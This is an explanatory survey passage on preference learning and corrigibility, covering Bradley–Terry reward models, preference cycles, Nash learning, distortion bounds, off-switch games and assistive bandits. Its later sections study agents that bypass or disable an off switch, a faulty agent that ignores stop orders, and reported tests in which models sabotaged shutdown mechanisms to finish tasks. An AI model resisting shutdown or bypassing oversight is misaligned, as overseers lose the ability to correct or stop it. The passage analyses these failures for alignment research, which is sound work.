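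After these corrections, the judge identified the biased answer in 82% of pairs, and the gains from adjusting β closely followed its accuracy. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, adjusting β raised the rate of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four types on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the judge's own ability to identify the right answers, and the comparisons with fixed and random β do not show how much the human ratings add.

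## What can be guaranteed when human preferences contradict one another?

Even if every comparison gets the right weight, a reward model gives each answer a single score. Scores put answers in order, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. But people sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

### How cycles arise

One person's preferences can form a cycle even when they follow a rule that seems sensible. Suppose a traveller takes the cheaper of two flights unless the other is at least two hours faster. Flight A costs $300 and takes eight hours, B costs $350 and takes seven, and C costs $400 and takes six. The traveller picks A over B and B over C, because the dearer flight saves only one hour each time, but picks C over A, because C saves two. Researchers have long debated whether real people's preferences form such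 cycles, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) cites work on the question going back to Tversky in 1969.

A group can also produce a cycle when everyone in it is consistent. Suppose each of these rankings belongs to a third of the raters:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

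Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority. If everyone picks the wrong answer by accident 20% of the time, each majority shrinks to 60%, since 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 60% win rate requires a score gap of log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41. The three gaps around the cycle, A − B, B − C and C − A, add up to zero for any scores, but three 60% win rates require them to add up to 1.22. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. If they hardly ever compare C with A, the best fit puts A about 0.81 above C and predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, when C actually wins 60%. The ranking therefore depends on how often the engineers show raters each pair.

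Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this procedure implicitly applies a voting rule called Borda. With unlimited data and no limits on the scores it can assign, a fitted reward model ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable, and critics object that it rewards blandness.

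### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues propose training without scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, engineers fit a preference model, which reads two answers together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Such a model can represent a cycle. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

best policy = the π that maximises [ min over π′ of P(people prefer π's answer to π′'s answer) ]

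This is a game between two policies, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls this solution a von Neumann winner.

In the 60% cycle, a policy that always answers A loses to one that always answers C, and always answering B or C can be beaten in the same way. A policy that picks each of the three answers with equal probability does not lose to any policy on average. Against A, it ties when it draws A, wins 40% of the time when it draws B, and wins 60% of the time when it draws C, which averages to 50%. The same average holds against B, C and any mixture of the three.

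Training approximates the equilibrium by having the language model and an opponent built from the current and starting models answer the same prompt. The preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer the language model's answer, and training uses that probability as the reward.

The equilibrium is also less sensitive than a reward model to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people, each of whom has one strict preference between two of three answers and is otherwise indifferent. Their preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, RLHF without a KL penalty always gives the first answer. If the shares shift to 34%, 33% and 33%, it always gives the second. The Nash policy gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases.

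The guarantee is that, on average, people do not prefer any other policy's answers to the Nash policy's. With a KL limit, this covers only policies within that limit. The answers need not be good for anyone. If 60% of raters choose a flattering answer over a correct one, the Nash policy always gives the flattering answer. If 51 people in 100 slightly prefer an answer that seriously harms the other 49, and everyone votes accurately, the Nash policy always gives that answer. In the cycle, whichever answer the mixture draws, people would choose some other answer over it 60% of the time, and each group gets its last choice a third of the time. This may be tolerable for a chatbot that answers thousands of questions, but less so for an agent that books one flight.

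### Richer representations expose more cycles

A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer turns this list into a score, so two answers with the same representation get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses how the representation affects the model's ability to predict raters' choices.

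They define a blurred win rate, which is the real win rate averaged over all pairs that the representation cannot tell apart. The excess loss measures how far the model falls short of a perfect predictor of the win rates. It splits exactly into two parts, each averaged over pairs of answers:

excess loss = KL(real ‖ blurred win rates) + KL(blurred ‖ predicted win rates)

The first part, the embedding loss, is the information that the representation discards. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly a single score fits what remains. In the 60% cycle, a representation that treats all three answers alike blurs the win rates to 50%. Its embedding loss is 0.020 for each pair of different answers, and its agreement cost is zero because equal scores fit the blurred rates perfectly. A representation that distinguishes all three answers has no embedding loss, but its agreement cost is 0.020.

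Their main theorem gives a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ × L² × P

Here e is the average squared difference between real and blurred win rates. P is the probability that three randomly drawn answers form a cycle in which every blurred win rate is at least ½ + δ, with less weight on lopsided cycles. L is the score gap that corresponds to a win rate of ½ + δ. The theorem covers reward models whose predictions are no more lopsided than the blurred win rates.

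For the 60% cycle with δ = 0.1 and a representation that distinguishes all three answers, e is 0 and L is 0.41. Three independent draws give three different answers with probability 2/9, and the weight is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so P is 0.053. The bound is therefore about 0.004. The true excess loss, including pairs that contain the same answer twice, is 0.013.

As the representation becomes richer, e never increases, while a lower bound on P never decreases. A larger network can therefore remove the embedding loss but not the loss caused by cycles in the raters' preferences. The analysis also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Dong and colleagues prove that training the representation and the scores together does not necessarily reduce either part.

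In experiments on simulated choices, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot replies, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as representations grew. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate size. The tradeoff alone cannot explain this minimum, because if each larger representation keeps everything in the smaller one, as the theory assumes, the last layer need not use the extra detail and the best achievable sum never rises. Imperfect fitting or limits on the scores could explain why it rose. The practical lesson is that when raters' preferences contain cycles, some prediction error will remain however good the network is. This does not amount to a general case for smaller representations.

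### How much average utility can be lost?

Predicting choices well is only a means to serving people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much utility people lose when an agent learns only from their comparisons. They assume that each person has their own utility for every answer, between 0 and 1, and compares answers by the Bradley–Terry rule with the same β. The distortion of a training method is

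the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve ÷ the average utility the trained policy achieves

in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means that people might get half the utility they could have had.

For Nash learning with unlimited comparisons, the distortion is at most

D = (β ÷ 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) ÷ (1 − exp(−β))

When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee lower distortion. Without a KL limit, RLHF amounts to choosing the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most D² and can reach about β when β is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers the upper bound to 2D, which is tighter when D exceeds 2.

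| β | How often people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one | Limit for Nash learning | Limit for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The guarantees get worse as people make fewer mistakes, because nearly error-free choices reveal little about how strongly people feel. The proof that no method can beat D uses this lack of information. Suppose β = 4.6 and there are 1,000 people, none of whom makes systematic errors. One special answer is worth 1 to about 45 of them and nothing to the rest. Each of many other answers is worth 0.02 to the other 955 and nothing to the 45. The 45 almost always vote for the special answer, the 955 vote against it only slightly more often than not, and every comparison comes out at about 50%. The special answer has a total utility of about 45 and each of the others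 has about 19, but the votes don't show which answer is special.

RLHF does much worse when a KL limit keeps the model close to its starting policy. Consider three answers with β = 10:

| Answer | Worth to 4,999 people | Worth to one person | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |
| Modest | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |

Popular wins nearly every comparison, but Niche beats it slightly more often than Modest does (0.025% against 0.022%) because it has one admirer. If almost all the comparisons involve Popular, the reward model scores Niche above Modest. If the starting model also hardly ever answers Popular, and the KL limit prevents training from changing that, RLHF moves the model towards Niche, whose average value is 1/500 of Modest's. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with β, and that it has no limit if engineers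 choose the two answers in each pair in a correlated way. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF, while Nash learning keeps its limit of D in all these cases.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They cap the scores and find that distortion in a representative case is roughly proportional to β × B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the mismatch. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. In the example, Popular would then be as rare in the comparisons as in the model's answers, so people would mostly compare Modest with Niche, and Modest would win 73% of the time. Engineers can therefore avoid much of the danger by collecting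 comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train.

Asking each person more than once could also help. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeated comparisons per person are enough to rank language models by average utility. Repetition reveals how strongly a person feels only if their errors vary between answers, so it adds no information when someone remembers their first answer and repeats it.

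### Guarantees for subgroups

A policy can do well on average but badly for a minority. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the limit D to many groups at once. The designer names the groups beforehand, and they may overlap, as people over 60 and people who work from home do. The method learns one policy whose answers can depend on the user's groups. During training, it keeps a separate mixture of answers for each group, blends the mixtures of the current user's groups, and updates them after that user's single comparison.

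With high probability, no group prefers any fixed mixture of answers to this policy by more than a small margin. As comparisons accumulate, the margin shrinks to zero and each group's distortion limit approaches D. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population. For four answers, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5 and a million comparisons chosen by the method, the theorem gives 95% confidence that the margin is at most 14 percentage points in a group with a tenth of the users, so such a group could still vote 57% to 43% against the policy.

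D remains the best possible limit if membership reveals nothing about what people want. Groups with similar tastes get a better one. Let W be the average utility of the group's best fixed mixture, and S the further utility members would gain if each received their own favourite. With unlimited comparisons, the policy gives the group at least

W − (D − 1) × S

If β is 4.6, W is 0.8 and S is 0.05, this is 0.73, so the distortion is at most 1.09. If all members share a favourite and the KL limit allows it, S is zero and nothing is lost.

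Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person in the training data. In the main test the comparisons always followed the ratings, which makes β infinite, so the welfare theorem gives no guarantee. The method's average distortion for the worst-off of six groups was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. Ordinary Nash learning improved on random choice for the population as a whole but made several subgroups worse off. The researchers chose the groups partly from a reserved sample of the ratings, so the gains may be smaller for groups chosen without that knowledge.

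### Is a cycle an error or a fact about values?

The traveller with three flights has a practical reason to treat the cycle as a mistake. Suppose they hold a ticket for flight A, and an agent offers to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $10 each time. The traveller prefers each new flight to the old one, so if the fee does not change their mind, they accept every swap and end up with the original ticket and $30 less. Some disagreements between people concern facts. If raters disagree about which of three doses of a drug is safe, and only one is, an agent that recommends each dose equally often recommends an unsafe one two times in three.

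The case for respecting a cycle is strongest when the cycle comes from pooling different people's preferences. In the example with three groups, everyone's ranking is coherent, but any single ranking of the answers overrules a majority on at least one pair. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard RLHF treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting judgements as noise around a shared truth, although the raters may disagree because they hold different values. In that case, correcting the cycle would mean deciding whose values count for less.

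The same 60% win rates can come from either source, but asking each person about all three pairs helps to tell them apart. If the population consists of the three consistent groups, and people slip independently on 20% of their answers, 16% of people will give circular answers. If everyone instead shares the same circular tendency and follows it 60% of the time on each pair, 28% will give circular answers. Even then, a person who answers consistently may be wrong about the drug, and someone who gives circular answers may be torn between two things they value, such as time and money.

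If the cycle is an error, the guarantee should be low regret by the preferences people would have after correcting it. That requires a human model that describes the error, which Nash learning does not include. If the cycle reflects a conflict of values between people, it makes more sense to require that no alternative be preferred on average, or that distortion be low in every group. The distortion bounds assume that each person has a utility function and errs only at random, so they do not cover the traveller. The Nash guarantee on comparisons does not need that assumption.

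Average utility is also only one way to weigh people's conflicting values. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a designer who cares about the worse-off would choose the first. The designer cannot tell which answer is which from one comparison per person, but two can be enough under further assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

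## Will an agent let itself be corrected by someone who makes mistakes?

Engineers cannot learn everything people want from comparisons collected in advance, so users also need to be able to correct an agent while it works. The simplest correction is to switch it off. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. But if its goal is to serve the user, the user's wish to stop it is evidence that it is about to do something wrong. Users also stop agents by mistake, and the more often they do, the weaker this evidence becomes.

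### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to one decision by the agent and at most one by the person. The agent is considering an action, such as paying for a flight, which has utility U for the person. The person knows U, while the agent has only probabilities for it. The agent moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch.
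2. It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action or switches the agent off.
3. It can switch itself off.

If the agent is off, the utility is 0. The agent's goal is the person's utility, so both players receive the same payoff:

| Agent's move | Payoff if the person presses the switch | Payoff if the person does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
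| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

If the person is rational, waiting for their decision is at least as good for the agent as acting at once or switching itself off, whatever the agent believes about U. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields U in the first case and 0 in the second. Acting at once yields U even when U is negative, and switching off yields 0 even when U is positive. Waiting is therefore strictly better than both if the agent thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

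Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 8 − 2 = 6 on average, and waiting for a rational person is worth 8. The extra 2 comes from the information in the person's decision. If lightning were as likely to hit the switch as the person is to press it, waiting would have no such advantage, because lightning would be equally likely to stop a good action or a bad one.

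An agent that is certain of U has nothing to learn about it from the person. If it knows that U is 10, acting yields 10, and waiting yields 10 multiplied by the probability that the person allows the action. Any chance that the person mistakenly switches it off therefore makes waiting worse than acting. If it knows that U is −10, switching itself off is better than waiting, unless the person is sure to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that when an agent is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational, and even then it is no better than the best alternative. They add that refusing to defer can be sensible. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

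### How many mistakes can the agent tolerate?

Most users are neither perfectly rational nor toddlers. Suppose again that the action is worth +10 with probability p, which is above one half, and −10 otherwise. The person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The two main options are then worth

acting at once: 10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 10 × (2p − 1)

waiting: 10 × p × (1 − e) − 10 × (1 − p) × e = 10 × (p − e)

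If the agent acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it waits, the person decides and is wrong with probability e. Both mistakes carry a penalty of 10 here, so waiting is better only when e is less than 1 − p.

| Agent's confidence p | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if e is 10% | Error rate at which the agent stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 8 | 10% |
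| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

An agent can therefore stop deferring to a user because it has become more confident, even though the user is as reliable as before. If its confidence is justified, the user benefits. But suppose the agent believes that p is 0.95 when p is really 0.7. It acts at once, which is worth 4 on average, although waiting would have been worth 6.

The threshold also depends on what is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, solve the game for any beliefs and any error rates. Their solution implies that waiting beats acting when

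(1 − p) × b × L > p × m × G

where G is the average gain from a good action, L the average loss from a bad one, b the probability that the person blocks a bad action, and m the probability that the person mistakenly blocks a good one. The left side is the harm that the person prevents, and the right side is the benefit that the person destroys. With p at 0.95, a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the agent should wait even if the person errs 34% of the time.

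This formula also covers systematic errors. A user who clicks "allow" on every request never blocks anything, so both sides of the formula are zero. The agent loses nothing by asking this user, but asking doesn't prevent any harm either.

Wängberg and colleagues describe an erring person as someone who sometimes tries to minimise their own utility. This is an odd account of human error, but it does not affect the result, because with only two options the wrong choice is also the worst one.

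Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a noisy-rational person, who allows the action with probability P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × U)). The agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then

σ² × β × average of P × (1 − P) − |μ| × probability of a correction

A correction is a decision that overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit of corrections depending on U, and the second is the loss they would cause if they happened at random, independently of U.

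When β = 1, μ = 2 and σ = 1, the action is almost certainly good, but the person would still stop it 16% of the time. The first term is 0.12 and the second is 0.31, so the agent acts at once. If σ rises to 4 while β and μ stay the same, the action has a 31% chance of being harmful. The first term is then about 1.3 and the second about 0.65, so the agent waits.

Designers could make an agent more deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but the user would be worse off. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person gained most when the agent's uncertainty matched the evidence. An agent that disregards what it knows about a traveller will reliably ask permission to book a flight, but it will choose the flight badly. The loss grows with the number of options the agent can choose from.

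The game also assumes that the person's decision is the agent's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

### Learning what the person wants before deciding

In these analyses, the researchers choose the agent's uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, instead derive it from a message the person sends the agent. The message contains the person's choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. Some of these choices are wrong, mostly where the options are close in value. The agent uses the choices to estimate the person's utility function and how uncertain that estimate is. It then decides whether to introduce a new recipe, keep the old one, or defer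 to the person, who may err again in the same way.

| | Agent certain of the person's utility | Agent uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational person | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected value is high enough |

The pattern matches the original game, but here the agent gets its information from a person who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations with 30 error-prone comparisons in each. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as a standard neural network does, never deferred. Three agents that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions even though two of them only approximated that uncertainty. An agent that treated a reward model's scores as exact would likewise have no reason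 to consult a fallible user.

Even a small penalty for asking can stop an agent from asking. An agent that is certain and faces a rational person is indifferent between acting and waiting, so any penalty makes it act. An uncertain agent asks only if the answer is worth more than the penalty. In the example with p = 0.8 and a rational person, the answer is worth 2, so the agent stops asking if the penalty for the user's time and annoyance is more than 2 per question. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the agent for asking.

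People sometimes cannot tell two options apart. In a second model, the person picks an option only if it is better by more than some limit, and otherwise accepts both. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the new recipe is worth 5.3 and the old one 5.0. The person accepts both, so if the agent defers, the result could be the value of either recipe, minus a small penalty for the person's imprecision. An agent that knows both values does better by introducing the new recipe itself. An uncertain agent's choice depends on whether it judges deferring by the worse or the better of the two possible results.

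Some options are hard to compare because people want several things at once. One job may pay more while another is closer to home. Benavoli and colleagues represent this with several utility functions, and call one option better only if it scores higher on all of them. Their conclusions about deference barely change, although many pairs of options can no longer be ranked. They expect agents to defer more often when there are several utility functions, because these are harder to learn than one, but they have not proved this.

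*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025), a follow-up paper by the same researchers, shows another problem with forcing people to choose between incomparable options. A person may pick the first today and the second tomorrow. This looks like error to the agent, and an agent that overestimates a person's error rate has less reason to defer. Standard RLHF forces raters to choose in this way. The remedy is to let them answer that they cannot choose, and to use a human model that allows for that answer.

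### The case against full obedience

An agent could avoid these calculations by always doing as it is told. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what the user would lose if it did. In the paper's model, a person gives an agent a series of orders, and the agent can follow each one or do something else. A blindly obedient agent always complies, while an inferring agent uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then takes the action that looks best by that estimate.

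The ideal inferring agent, with a correct model of the person and correct starting beliefs, does at least as well on average as the obedient agent, because it can still follow the order when that looks best. The two agents behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational.

Suppose a traveller has told an agent to book the direct flight 95 times out of 100 when prices were equal, and now asks for a flight with one stop at the same price. The new order is probably a slip. An agent that always obeys books the one-stop flight, while an agent that infers what the traveller wants from past orders books the direct one. As the inferring agent learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are the best available. If 80% of a person's orders are the best available, it ends up obeying about 80% of them. The worse the person's orders, the more the agent can eventually improve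 on them, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

These advantages depend on the agent's model, though a wrong β is again harmless if the agent picks the preferences that best explain the orders. A wrong β can mislead the ideal agent, which also uses prior beliefs about the person, because β determines how heavily it weighs the orders against those beliefs.

Leaving out something the person cares about does more damage than including something irrelevant. Suppose an agent considers price and journey time but not legroom. When a tall user orders a slower, more expensive flight with more space, the agent treats the choice as a mistake and overrides it. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, agents with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Agents that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary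 at first, but eventually reached the best possible performance.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. An agent that picks the preferences that best explain a person's orders will follow the first order if any preferences would make that order the best choice. The agent therefore starts by obeying every order for a trial period of, say, ten orders. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever received. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the results of agents with missing features and did not hurt the others. For now, Milli and colleagues advise building agents that err on the side of obedience.

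### When the agent is uncertain about the wrong thing

An agent can be uncertain about a person's preferences and still ignore every order to stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the family of games that includes the off-switch game. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. Only the person knows θ, and the two values are equally likely. Shutting down is worth 0.

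In one agent out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. The faulty agent therefore believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is uncertain about θ and can learn about it from the person's orders, but no value of θ would make it stop. With probability 5%, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. The remaining 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the person orders.

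The theorems about deference do not rule this out, because they assume that the agent interprets the person's behaviour correctly. A wrong prior can do the same damage as a wrong reward function. If an agent starts out certain that an action is harmless, it will conclude that a person who orders it to stop has made a mistake.

Engineers could instead program the agent to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. In Carey's example, this makes the average positive again, at 0.9. The person orders the safe action and then a shutdown. The working agents take the safe action and earn 1, while the faulty ones take the risky action but then shut down and earn 0. But if a faulty agent can reach its goal without giving the person a chance to press the button, it will.

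If the agent gets a large reward for shutting down, it will shut itself down even when it is working properly, and achieve nothing. A more careful scheme gives the agent exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing once it had reached the button. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the agent's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for instance because the agent can use the button's hardware for something else. Carey argues for guarantees that rest on fewer assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified.

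### Private information

Even when a person is perfectly rational and an agent's model is correct, the two may do better if the agent sometimes acts without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when each knows something the other does not. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

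| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user learns nothing about the code and decides by its average value, which is −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0. The user therefore allows it only on version 2.0, and the average result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The best plan is for the agent to run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code. The user still allows modern code only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

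If the user knows everything relevant that the agent knows, the agent can always wait without loss. However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information can make an agent defer less. In a variant of the example, the agent always waits when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the full number, the best plan is for the agent to run one kind of code without asking. Giving the agent less information or letting it send short messages can also make it defer less.

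Garber and colleagues also consider a user who never asks what the agent's decision to wait implies about the code, which is a mild form of bounded rationality. The same effects occur with this user, so they do not depend on clever coordination. Giving this user more information can even reduce the average payoff, which cannot happen when both players follow the best joint plan.

If the agent can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always defer to the user without loss. An LLM agent can write such a report, but after a long task the user may not have time to read it all.

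### Ranking deference above everything else

In all these games, an agent defers only when deferring helps it achieve something else. Designers can also make deference itself a goal. In the December follow-up, Benavoli and colleagues explain why adding a reward for obedience is not enough. If obeying a shutdown order is worth 1,000 points and completing a task is worth 1,001, the agent resists. They cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. They propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. The priority has to be on obeying the instruction rather than on being off, because an agent that always preferred to be off would try to get someone to press the button.

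Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, develops a related design with five goals, which the agent adds up using fixed weights. ("Corrigible" means open to correction.) In order of priority, they are:

1. Deference, which scores +1 if the agent proposes its action and waits, and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
2. Access to the off switch, with a penalty for changing the chance that the switch works.
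3. Truthfulness, which scores +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution, with a penalty of up to 1 for changing which other goals remain within reach.
5. The task, which scores the person's utility, somewhere between −B and B.

Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy always waits, tells the truth, minimizes side effects and leaves the switch alone. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. The proof compares the worst result of waiting with the best result of not waiting. Suppose the weights are 100, 50, 40, 30 and 1, and B is 10. At worst, an agent that waits also lies, incurs the full caution penalty and fails at the task, scoring 100 − 40 − 30 − 10 = 20. At best, an agent that acts alone is truthful, cautious and successful, scoring −100 + 40 + 10 = −50. Any policy that sometimes acts alone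 would therefore score higher if it waited instead. Similar comparisons show that the agent should not lie or cause avoidable side effects.

This proof doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the person's preferences, how often the person errs, or what each of them knows. The agent therefore defers even if it is certain of the person's preferences, and it waits in both the toddler and file-deletion examples.

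The guarantee depends on the agent having the right scores. Nayebi proves that if the agent learns them with small errors, the probability that it acts alone, lies or causes avoidable side effects remains small. With the weights above and a smallest caution penalty of 1, the upper limit on this probability is about 0.15 × (planning error + 4 × scoring error). If both errors are 0.1, the limit is 7%. But the scoring error is the largest in any situation, not the average, so a sign error in the deference score, like the one in Carey's example, would change the total by 200 points and make the limit meaningless. The design reduces what engineers have to get right to five scores and their weights, but it does not remove Carey's objection.

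For tasks with several steps, the guarantee is much weaker. The proof requires the immediate gain from waiting to exceed anything the agent could gain later by not waiting. As stated, this condition can hold only if the discount factor γ is below one half. Nayebi suggests capping rewards to get around this. The upper bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of steps. At γ = 0.4, it includes a factor that exceeds 6,000 after ten steps, so the learned scores would have to be extremely accurate.

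An agent that people can correct does not necessarily benefit them. Nayebi uses two examples to prove that neither property implies the other. In the first, an action is worth −2 and switching the agent off is worth −1, but the overseer approves every request. The agent proposes the action, describes it truthfully, waits for approval and carries it out. It meets the standards of correctability, yet the person ends up with −2. In the second, the action is always slightly beneficial, and the agent disables its off switch and acts. The person is better off but could not have stopped the agent.

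To guarantee that deferring also benefits the person, Nayebi assumes that the overseer is vigilant, meaning that they switch the agent off whenever their evidence suggests that its action is worse than being off. Nayebi also assumes that being off is not harmful on average. Vigilance is close to the perfect rationality assumed in the original off-switch game. Human error therefore no longer affects whether the agent defers, but it still affects whether deferring benefits the person.

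In the earlier example, if the agent's 95% confidence is justified and the person errs 10% of the time, always waiting reduces the average result from 9 to 8.5. If the action is actually good only 70% of the time, waiting raises the average from 4 to 6. If a toddler presses the switch at random, waiting cuts the average from 9 to 4.5, even when the agent is right about everything.

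## Can an agent help people who do not yet know what they want?

An agent that defers to a user's decisions, or learns from their choices, relies on the user knowing roughly what they want. But people often learn what they want only by trying things. Someone who has just moved to a city does not know which restaurants they like, and their first few choices are mostly guesses. An agent that treats those guesses as preferences may stop looking for better restaurants too early.

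### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study this problem with a standard model of learning by trial and error. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, like slot machines, whose average rewards the player does not know at first. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an option, based on how earlier ones turned out.
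2. The agent sees the request and picks either that option or another one.
3. The person finds out how good the result is, but the agent does not.

Suppose an agent orders a user's lunch each day from one of two restaurants, A or B. The user enjoys 80% of meals from A and 50% of meals from B, but neither the user nor the agent knows this at the start.

An agent could easily help a user who already knew that A was better and made only random mistakes, by ordering whatever the user had requested most often. If the user asks for A 60% of the time, the bound that Chan and colleagues prove limits the expected loss to about 15 enjoyable meals in total, however long the arrangement lasts. No agent can guarantee such a limit for a user who is still learning, because the total loss from trial and error grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

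The same rule can also fail completely when the user is still learning. Suppose the user always asks for the restaurant with the better average so far. There is a 10% chance that the first meal from A disappoints and the first from B pleases. If that happens, the user never asks for A again, so its average stays at zero, and an agent that follows the most frequent request settles on B too. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of failure has a positive probability in a similar case, where the user knows the average reward of only one of the two options.

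An agent can help if the user most often requests the option with the best average so far. The agent orders from each restaurant on a fixed schedule, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise follows the user's most frequent request. The user learns from the scheduled orders what A is like and comes to request it most often, so the share of meals from B shrinks towards zero. This corrects both too little exploration and random slips by the user.

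Chan and colleagues also prove a necessary condition. If there are N options, each equally likely to be the best, and the agent picks a wrong one with probability at most f, the user's requests must carry at least

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

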